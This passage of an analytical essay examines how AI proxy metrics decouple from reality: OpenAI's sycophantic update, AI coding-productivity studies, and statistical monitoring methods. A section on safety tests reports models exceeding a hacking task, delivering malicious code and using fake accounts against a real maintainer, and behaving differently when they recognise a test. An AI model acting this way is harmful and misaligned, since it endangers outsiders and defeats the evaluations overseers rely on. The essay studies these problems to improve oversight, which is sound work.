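Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on topics such as maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results, including those on behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. None of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some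 time.

Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, while others were more worried about its tone and style. Nobody had asked the testers to look for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to go by the favourable numbers rather than these impressions.

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because thumbs-up ratings were now part of both the training reward and the test, so the test was no longer a held-out score in the previous section's sense. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up ratings should do well in the test whether or not its replies are more useful.

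The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt late that night and began a rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Detection took about three days from the start of the rollout, compared with a year and a half for Google Flu Trends' overestimates. But the testers had doubts before the launch, and OpenAI lacked a rule for acting on them.

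User feedback thus helped expose the problem, though it had also helped hide it. The posts don't say which kind of feedback helped expose it. Written complaints are a likely candidate, since a user can't explain with a thumbs-up that a reply was pleasant but dishonest.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, introduce an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said it would block launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good. A sycophancy test should catch another sycophantic update, but not a fault that nobody has thought of. Expert testers might catch a new fault, but their false-alarm rate is unknown because OpenAI does not report how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless.

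This was probably a decoupling that grew out of an old weakness. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, so ratings were never an unbiased measure of usefulness. GDPNow's treatment of gold was a similar flaw that did little harm until conditions changed. However, the evidence is OpenAI's own judgement. Neither post gives figures for ratings or sycophancy before and after the update, or reports a test of the model retrained without the new signal.

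### Code written and code shipped

Companies that use AI to write software often measure its benefit by counting what programmers produce, such as commits, pull requests and releases. A commit is a saved bundle of changes to the code. A pull request is a request for colleagues to review a set of changes and merge them into the shared version, and a release is a numbered version packaged for users. Commits and pull requests are quick to count, but the people paying for the software care whether it works and whether anyone uses it.

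*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. A comparison with other developers at the time would have been less reliable because many of them were using AI privately. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting each of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

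| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The widely quoted comparison of a 180% rise in commits with a 30% rise in releases uses figures that cover different tools. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because such agents can't release software directly. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, so the number of commits per release still rose by more than 80%.

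Demirer and colleagues also looked for a slower and more meaningful outcome in four software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in two of the marketplaces and hardly at all in one. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them, and a growing share of new apps don't attract even a modest number of users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

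The researchers' explanation for the smaller effect on releases is that people still have to review, combine and release the code. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with further effort. If the earlier output grows by a factor of *A* while that effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

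Here θ measures how strongly the stage responds to a small increase in the earlier output, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of that output can replace human effort. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ −3. If θ is 0.5 (an invented value), 2.8 times as many commits raise the next stage's output by only 24%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by no more than 26%. The researchers estimated σ from the same shrinking effects that the model is meant to explain, so the good fit is not independent evidence that people are the bottleneck.

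A second study seems more favourable to AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers were writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a factor of 1.46 to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase happened across all developers at about the same time, so the researchers could not tell whether AI had caused it.

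He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Public targets invite gaming, but the easiest way to game this one, splitting work into smaller pieces, would have made pull requests smaller. Pull requests for features and bug fixes increased fastest in number, so the extra ones were not mainly routine maintenance.

As a slower measure of quality, He and colleagues used reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier changes. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly over the period. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out other harms, because reverts miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

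Rapid growth can also hide a rise in the failure rate. Suppose a team merged 100 changes three months ago and handles 150 pull requests this month, and that failures take three months to appear. If 2% of the older changes fail, the team makes 2 reverts this month, or 1.3% of its pull requests. If 3% fail, it makes 3, or 2%. A team whose revert share had always been 2% would see no change, even though its failure rate had risen from 2% to 3%.

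Reverts also depend on somebody noticing a fault, and the share of this company's pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. AI reviewers may catch many of the same faults, but the study doesn't measure how well they do.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports the same trend in data from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024. The figure was 46% for pull requests without traceable AI use.

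The two studies need not conflict, because they compare activity with different outcomes. Demirer and colleagues asked whether more code led to more releases and more use, while He and colleagues asked whether developers later undid the changes. Suppose a team doubles its merged changes from 100 to 200 a month, but still reverts 2% of them and publishes one release a month. Each release now contains twice as many changes. Whether users are better off depends on what those changes do, which neither the revert share nor the number of releases measures. The studies also differ in setting, since the first covers public projects on GitHub and the second covers one company that gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools.

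The GitHub study shows a decoupling between commits and software releases. The old ratio between them no longer holds, so using it to estimate releases from commits would greatly overstate their number. The company study shows no decoupling between pull requests and code that lasts, though reverts are a weak test of that. However, it does show a decoupling between merging and human review. About nine in ten merged pull requests used to be reviewed by another person, but by the end of the study this had fallen to about two in three.

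### Safety tests that models recognise

In a safety test, evaluators put a model in a staged situation and record how often it does something it shouldn't. This rate is a proxy for how often the model would do the same in real use. If the model can recognise the test and then behaves differently, the rate may be a poor guide to its behaviour in real use.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, challenged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to hack a simulated network and retrieve protected data. The model had access to the real internet, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's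 software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. According to AISI (2026), no harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then built 100 fully simulated hacking challenges to find out how common such attacks are (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). The table shows how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason in its written reasoning.

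| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
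| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, while OpenAI's newer models attacked more often. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but Opus 5.5 mostly gave reasons of principle, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often where attacking is easier.

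Another possible explanation for the improvement in the Claude models is that the later ones recognised the test. The possibility of being in an alignment test (a test of whether a model acts as intended) came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs. It came up much more often in the later models' reasoning, and they were also more likely to identify the test's purpose when the researchers asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say that they can't confidently credit the lower attack rates to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news article, AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

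A simple formula shows why the cause matters. If *s* is the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, then

attack rate = s × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose two models both attack in 60% of the test runs they don't identify as tests, and never in the ones they do. The older model identifies 2% of tests and the newer one 95%. The attack rate in testing falls from 59% to 3%, although the newer model is just as likely to attack when it doesn't identify a test. If it misclassifies 10% of real tasks as tests, it will attack in 54% of comparable real tasks.

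The test would still predict behaviour in real use if the model were equally likely to suspect a test in both settings. This is possible, since Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models say they are in a simulation even in real use. The test's predictive value depends on the difference between the two rates of suspicion, but a safety test measures only the rate during testing.

Testers could count only the runs in which the model never mentions a test, but that may leave few runs. Suppose a model makes no attacks in 300 runs. If all 300 are informative, the upper limit on its true attack rate is 1%, at 95% confidence. If it mentioned a test in 285 of them, the limit based on the other 15 is 18%. A model may also recognise a test without writing it down. Mythos 5 mentioned an alignment test in 2% of runs but identified one in 45% when asked afterwards, though the question may have prompted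 some of those answers.

Recognising a simulation can bias the result in the other direction, because a model that concludes nobody in the scenario is real may attack more freely than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may be too high an estimate for a real challenge. The attacks were still outside its instructions, and a model can be wrong about being in a simulation. In four earlier incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as simulated.

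A low score on one test did not carry over even to a similar test. In another experiment, the researchers restarted the original July task at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, with simulated tools in place of the internet. GPT-5.5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 all frequently continued the attack, though they had attacked in at most 1% of the 100-scenario runs. The starting point probably explains part of the difference, because they were continuing a half-finished attack instead of deciding whether to begin one.

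The same experiment tested a simpler proxy, asking a model whether an action would be wrong. The restarted models worked from a summary of the task so far, to which the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it attacked in every run. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

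Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Nothing suggests that the answers were ever a good guide to behaviour in such tasks, so this proxy seems to have been weak from the start.

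Test recognition also affects how far a clean result can be trusted. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four advanced models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. It confirmed no cases of sabotage, but how far this result applies to real coding work depends on whether the models treated the assignment as real.

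None of these attack rates comes from ordinary use. The closest comparison is the July incident, which involved real people. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 21% of those runs and attempted an attack in 60% of the simulated ones. The two percentages can't be compared directly, because the tasks differed and the first figure also counts other kinds of misconduct. But Mythos 5 sometimes attacked outsiders during hacking challenges in both settings, so for this model the simulated test correctly indicated a real risk. There is no such comparison for the newer Claude models. Their lower scores could mean that they behave better or that the test doesn't track their behaviour in use, and the evidence so far establishes neither.

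## Which methods work on AI systems, and under what conditions

Methods from disease surveillance and economic nowcasting work on an AI system only if its operator has a benchmark to check the proxy against. Epidemiologists could compare web searches with clinic visits, and BLS could compare its survey with tax records, but nobody has such a benchmark for how the newer Claude models behave in ordinary use. The methods therefore suit narrow tasks with a checkable result, such as a refund, much better than open-ended advice or rare harms.

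*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) draws on practitioners' views from three workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran in 2025, and on a review of 87 papers. Participants complained about missing ground truth, unsettled performance baselines and the pace of vendors' releases, and some raised Goodhart's law. These opinions do not show how common each problem is, but the problems closely correspond to failures of the conditions that methods borrowed from other fields rely on.

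| Method | What it needs | Does a deployed AI system supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with benchmark data | Trusted outcomes for a random sample, on a regular schedule | Often for narrow tasks, rarely for open-ended advice |
| Recalibration with past gaps | A gap that changes slowly | Only between releases |
| Cross-checks before outcomes arrive | A second measure with different errors | Yes if account records exist, mostly no if the second measure is another AI judge |
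| CUSUM and similar alarms | A stable period in which to learn the normal level | Briefly, because releases interrupt it |
| Break test at a known date | The date, and enough data on both sides | Yes for announced releases, no for silent changes |
| Search for a break at an unknown date | A long history | Seldom |
| Prediction-powered estimates | Recent random labels and a judge that agrees with them fairly well | Yes, if the operator pays for labels |
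| Label-free monitors | An unchanged relation between inputs and outcomes | Nobody can tell without labels |
| Anchor sets | Private items that still resemble current work | Yes, but they go out of date |
| Held-out gold score | A measure that neither training nor selection uses | Only if the operator protects it |
| Random checks for failures | Failures common enough to appear in the sample | Yes for ordinary mistakes, no for rare harms |

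### The support company's weekly alarm

Suppose the support company has improved its assistant, which now solves 80% of customers' problems, and staff check 300 random conversations a week instead of 100 a month. The solved share then falls to 75%, while the satisfaction rating stays the same. For one week's audit:

standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 300) ≈ 2.3 percentage points

shift = 5 / 2.3 ≈ 2.2 standard errors

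The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average delay for Page's CUSUM alarm, with the settings used earlier, as 4.0 observations for a shift of two standard errors and 2.6 for a shift of three. The company's alarm would therefore take three to four weeks on average to detect the fall, and would give a false alarm about once every 18 years. With 100 audits a month, the same fall would take more than seven months to detect.

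This is a good result for a modest change, but it depends on the company knowing that 80% is the normal level, sampling conversations at random, and learning the outcomes immediately.

### Late and selective labels

If auditors have to wait six weeks to see whether a refund has arrived, the alarm comes about ten weeks after the fall. Even with ten times as many audits, the delay would be at least seven weeks.

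*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested delayed labels with a mental health classifier. One detector reacted soon after the classifier got worse if labels arrived immediately, but never reacted if they arrived a month late. The simulation lasted only 20 steps, though, and the delay took up 18 of them, so the detector might have reacted in a longer test.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that an estimate is only out of date if the delay is unrelated to the system's decisions and to the outcomes. Otherwise, the delay can also bias the estimate. Suppose 240 of the week's 300 conversations were solved, but failures come to light sooner because customers complain. After two weeks, the auditors might have confirmed 50 of the 60 failures but only 120 of the 240 successes. The solved share would appear to be 120/170, or 71%,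 when it was still 80%. The company should therefore wait until nearly all of a week's outcomes are known, or compare each week with earlier weeks as they stood after the same number of days.

Customer surveys are a poor substitute for the missing outcomes. In a workshop that Rao and colleagues describe, one participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

Label-free monitors can detect some changes before the labels arrive. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) simulated label delays of 30 to 180 days using about 590,000 transactions from a fraud dataset. A combination of label-free signals detected every change that affected the inputs but, as in the loan experiment, missed changes that left the inputs the same. Fraudsters try to cause this second kind of change by making their transactions resemble legitimate ones.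 Solozobov warns that tools that estimate a model's accuracy from its own confidence typically overstate accuracy after such a change.

The support company can do better by checking within a day whether the assistant entered the refund in the account. This check is also a proxy, so the company still needs the six-week outcomes to see whether entered refunds keep arriving.

### Frequent releases

A company that changes its model every two months has little time to learn what is normal. If it sets the normal level by averaging the first four weeks of audits after a release, the standard error of that average is half the weekly one. About one time in six, the average will be too high by at least half a weekly standard error, which makes every later week look worse than it is by the same amount. When the error is exactly half a weekly standard error, a false alarm comes after 38 weeks on average,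 instead of 18 years. With 26 weeks of audits behind the normal level, an equally unlikely error would cause a false alarm about every four years.

The company can avoid this problem by comparing each week's solved share with a fixed requirement, such as 80%. This needs no history, but it only tests whether the assistant is good enough, not whether the rating still tracks the solved share.

Releases also make monitoring easier, because the company knows when the relation is most likely to change and can use a known-date test such as Chow's. It can also restart its CUSUM at each release with the total already halfway to the limit. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this head start cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of two standard errors from 4.0 observations to 2.4. For an alarm that detects shifts in both directions, the average time between false alarms drops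 only from 465 observations to 430. The head start helps only with faults that are present from the release, since the total drifts back towards zero if nothing is wrong.

A company doesn't need a stable history if it runs the old and new versions side by side. If it assigns customers to them at random, both versions get the same mix of questions in the same weeks, and the same staff can audit both without knowing which one they are checking. The company can then compare each version's solved share and the gap between that share and its rating.

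This requires more labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the solved share from 80% to 75%, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the company needs about 1,100 audits of each version, or more than seven weeks of its audits. If it already knew the old version's solved share exactly, about 530 audits of the new version would be enough.

Side-by-side runs are much cheaper for AI judges because both versions can grade the same stored conversations. If the two versions disagree on 5% of 10,000 conversations, the standard error of the difference in their pass rates is only about 0.2 percentage points. The company can measure the change without human labels, but it needs them to find out which judge is right. If a provider changes the judge without announcing it, the company has no old version to run, so it also needs anchors with stored grades.

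*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends keeping a reference sample fixed for comparisons, reviewing separately whether it still resembles current work, and starting a new series when it no longer does.

### Checks that become targets

Training against a detector can make it useless, and so can ordinary use. Jarmak points out that if a program retries until a monitor doesn't flag the output, it selects for outputs the monitor misses, even if nobody trains the model.

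Suppose 20% of the assistant's draft replies to refund requests contain a false promise. A monitor catches 90% of these and never flags a good reply, and the program redrafts each flagged reply until one passes. Of every 100 first drafts, 80 are good and 2 contain a false promise that the monitor misses, so 2/82, or 2.4%, of the replies customers receive contain one, down from 20%. But because every reply sent has passed the monitor, the number of flags on sent replies would always be zero, however many false promises got through. The company should record how often the monitor flags first drafts, and use a different check for the replies it sends.

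A better metric cannot remove this problem entirely. Jarmak cites a theorem by Skalse and colleagues, which implies that if two measures rank behaviour differently, some change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other. The theorem covers all possible behaviour, so it doesn't show whether a particular system will find such a change, or how much optimisation pressure that would take.

The practical defence is to control who can influence the check. In Jarmak's own code-review system, the reviewing program reads its rules from a version of the code that the proposed change cannot alter. Similarly, the support company could have staff outside the assistant's team choose which conversations to audit.

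### Judges that are wrong together

A company short of human labels may ask several AI judges to vote. This helps only if they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on pairs of answers for which the better answer was known. They convert *n* judges with an average error correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

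effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The three judges were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1 / 0.56, or about 1.8. Ten judgements from five smaller open models, each used with two prompts, had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judgements.

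The three leading models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of conversations, independent errors would coincide on 0.64% of them, and 7.7 times that is about 5%. A company that sent only disagreements to human reviewers would then miss about 60% of each judge's mistakes, compared with 8% if the errors were independent. Human reviewers therefore also need a random sample of the conversations on which the judges agree.

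Choosing judges from different companies may not make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated among leading judges from different providers (0.42) as among three Gemini judges (0.40). Combining leading models with weaker open ones gave more independent evidence, since errors across the two groups had a correlation of only 0.07, but it did not always give better verdicts. On one dataset, a vote by the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven. On a safety dataset, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

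Shared training data is a plausible cause of these common errors, but nobody has isolated its effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI judge and found that they agreed with each other more than with human labels. The study lists four possible explanations, which its data cannot separate: shared training, overly literal reading of the instructions, unwritten conventions among the raters, and disagreement between raters. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the human labels.

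For the support company, account records are a better cross-check than a second judge. They can also be wrong, for instance when a payment fails after staff have recorded it, but a persuasive reply doesn't make that mistake more likely.

### Targets without agreed benchmark data

For some targets, developers cannot get trusted labels however much they spend. A developer may want to know whether its assistant is good for users over several years, but people disagree about what counts as good, and much else affects users' lives in that time. Rao and colleagues list metrics for benefits to people among the field's gaps. Without benchmark data to compare against, no statistical test can show that satisfaction or frequent use has stopped tracking welfare.

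Developers can replace such a target with a narrower one. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how clinicians judged whether replies to distressed users were desirable. Any two clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of replies. If their mistakes were independent and equally likely in both directions, agreement of 74% would mean that each was right about 85% of the time. A true fall in good replies from 80% to 75% would then look like a fall of 3.5 points, and detecting it would take nearly three times as many labels as it would with error-free ratings. More labels can compensate for independent mistakes, but not for mistakes that most clinicians share. The ratings also don't cover what happened to users afterwards.

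Experiments can measure later outcomes if developers choose ones they can observe. In a five-week trial at Netflix, Kong and colleagues compared users who saw AI-written explanations with users who saw none. The explanations raised viewing of unfamiliar titles by 0.2%, and sessions in which people found something to play by 0.3%. This is evidence that the explanations were useful, but not that the judges' scores track usefulness, because the judges had checked every explanation users saw. The results also don't show whether watching more unfamiliar titles makes people better off.

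### Harms too rare to sample

If a system fails at a rate *r*, the chance that *n* independent checks find no failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence:

upper limit ≈ 3 / n

A failure rate of 1% is therefore compatible with 300 clean audits in a week, just as it is with 300 safety tests without an attack. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service for estimating how many records match a description, uses the less strict 90% level, where the upper limit on the failure rate is 2.3/n for n clean checks, or about 0.8% for 300.

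Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 clean checks, or almost two years of the company's audits. Even a system that is safe enough, with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, has only a 22% chance of passing all 30,000. And if the company releases a new model during those two years, the earlier checks were done on a system it no longer uses.

Rare harms matter to large services, but small random samples can easily miss them. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a random sample of 300 messages would have a 3% chance of including one.

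Targeted sampling can find many more. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of all others. In a million messages, it would flag about 90 real cases and 1,000 false ones, so reviewers who read 300 flagged messages would see about 25 real cases. They could judge how well the assistant responds to the cases the detector finds, but not to the 10 it misses, which are scattered among nearly a million unflagged messages. To estimate an overall rate, the company must also sample unflagged messages and weight each group by its share of the traffic. This brings back the original problem that a random sample contains few real cases.

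Tests of difficult cases have a similar limitation. On more than 1,000 hard conversations about mental health, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards rose from 27% to 92% after an update to GPT-5. Unsatisfactory replies therefore fell by 89% on the test, but by an estimated 65% in challenging mental health conversations in real use. For conversations about suicide and self-harm, they fell by 61% on the test and by an estimated 65% in real use. OpenAI says that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic, and that changes in its methods may make later figures hard to compare with earlier ones.

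Developers with full access to a model can estimate some rare rates by making the failure more common. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start with a model before and after safety training. They measure how the training changed the probability of each next token, then reverse and exaggerate that change until the failure is frequent. After labelling one batch of outputs, they estimate how quickly the failure rate drops on the way back to the trained model:

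rare rate = rate in the batch × exp(−slope × distance)

In one batch, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at a distance of 5.5 from the trained model. With an invented slope of 1.5, the trained model's estimated failure rate is 0.121 × exp(−8.25), or about 1 in 32,000. If the true slope were 10% lower, the failure rate would be 2.3 times as high.

Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. The method measured rates down to about 1 in 100,000 with about 1,000 labelled outputs, while direct sampling can take hundreds of thousands. However, its estimates are less precise than those from direct sampling, and they apply only to the prompts developers tested, not to everything users ask. Developers also have to name the failure in advance, so the method cannot discover new ones. They need both versions of the model and the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

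*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no second version of the model. It generates many outputs at once from the original model and uses the model's internal activations to repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished outputs that look likely to end in the failure. A company that rents its model would usually have to ask the provider to run either method.
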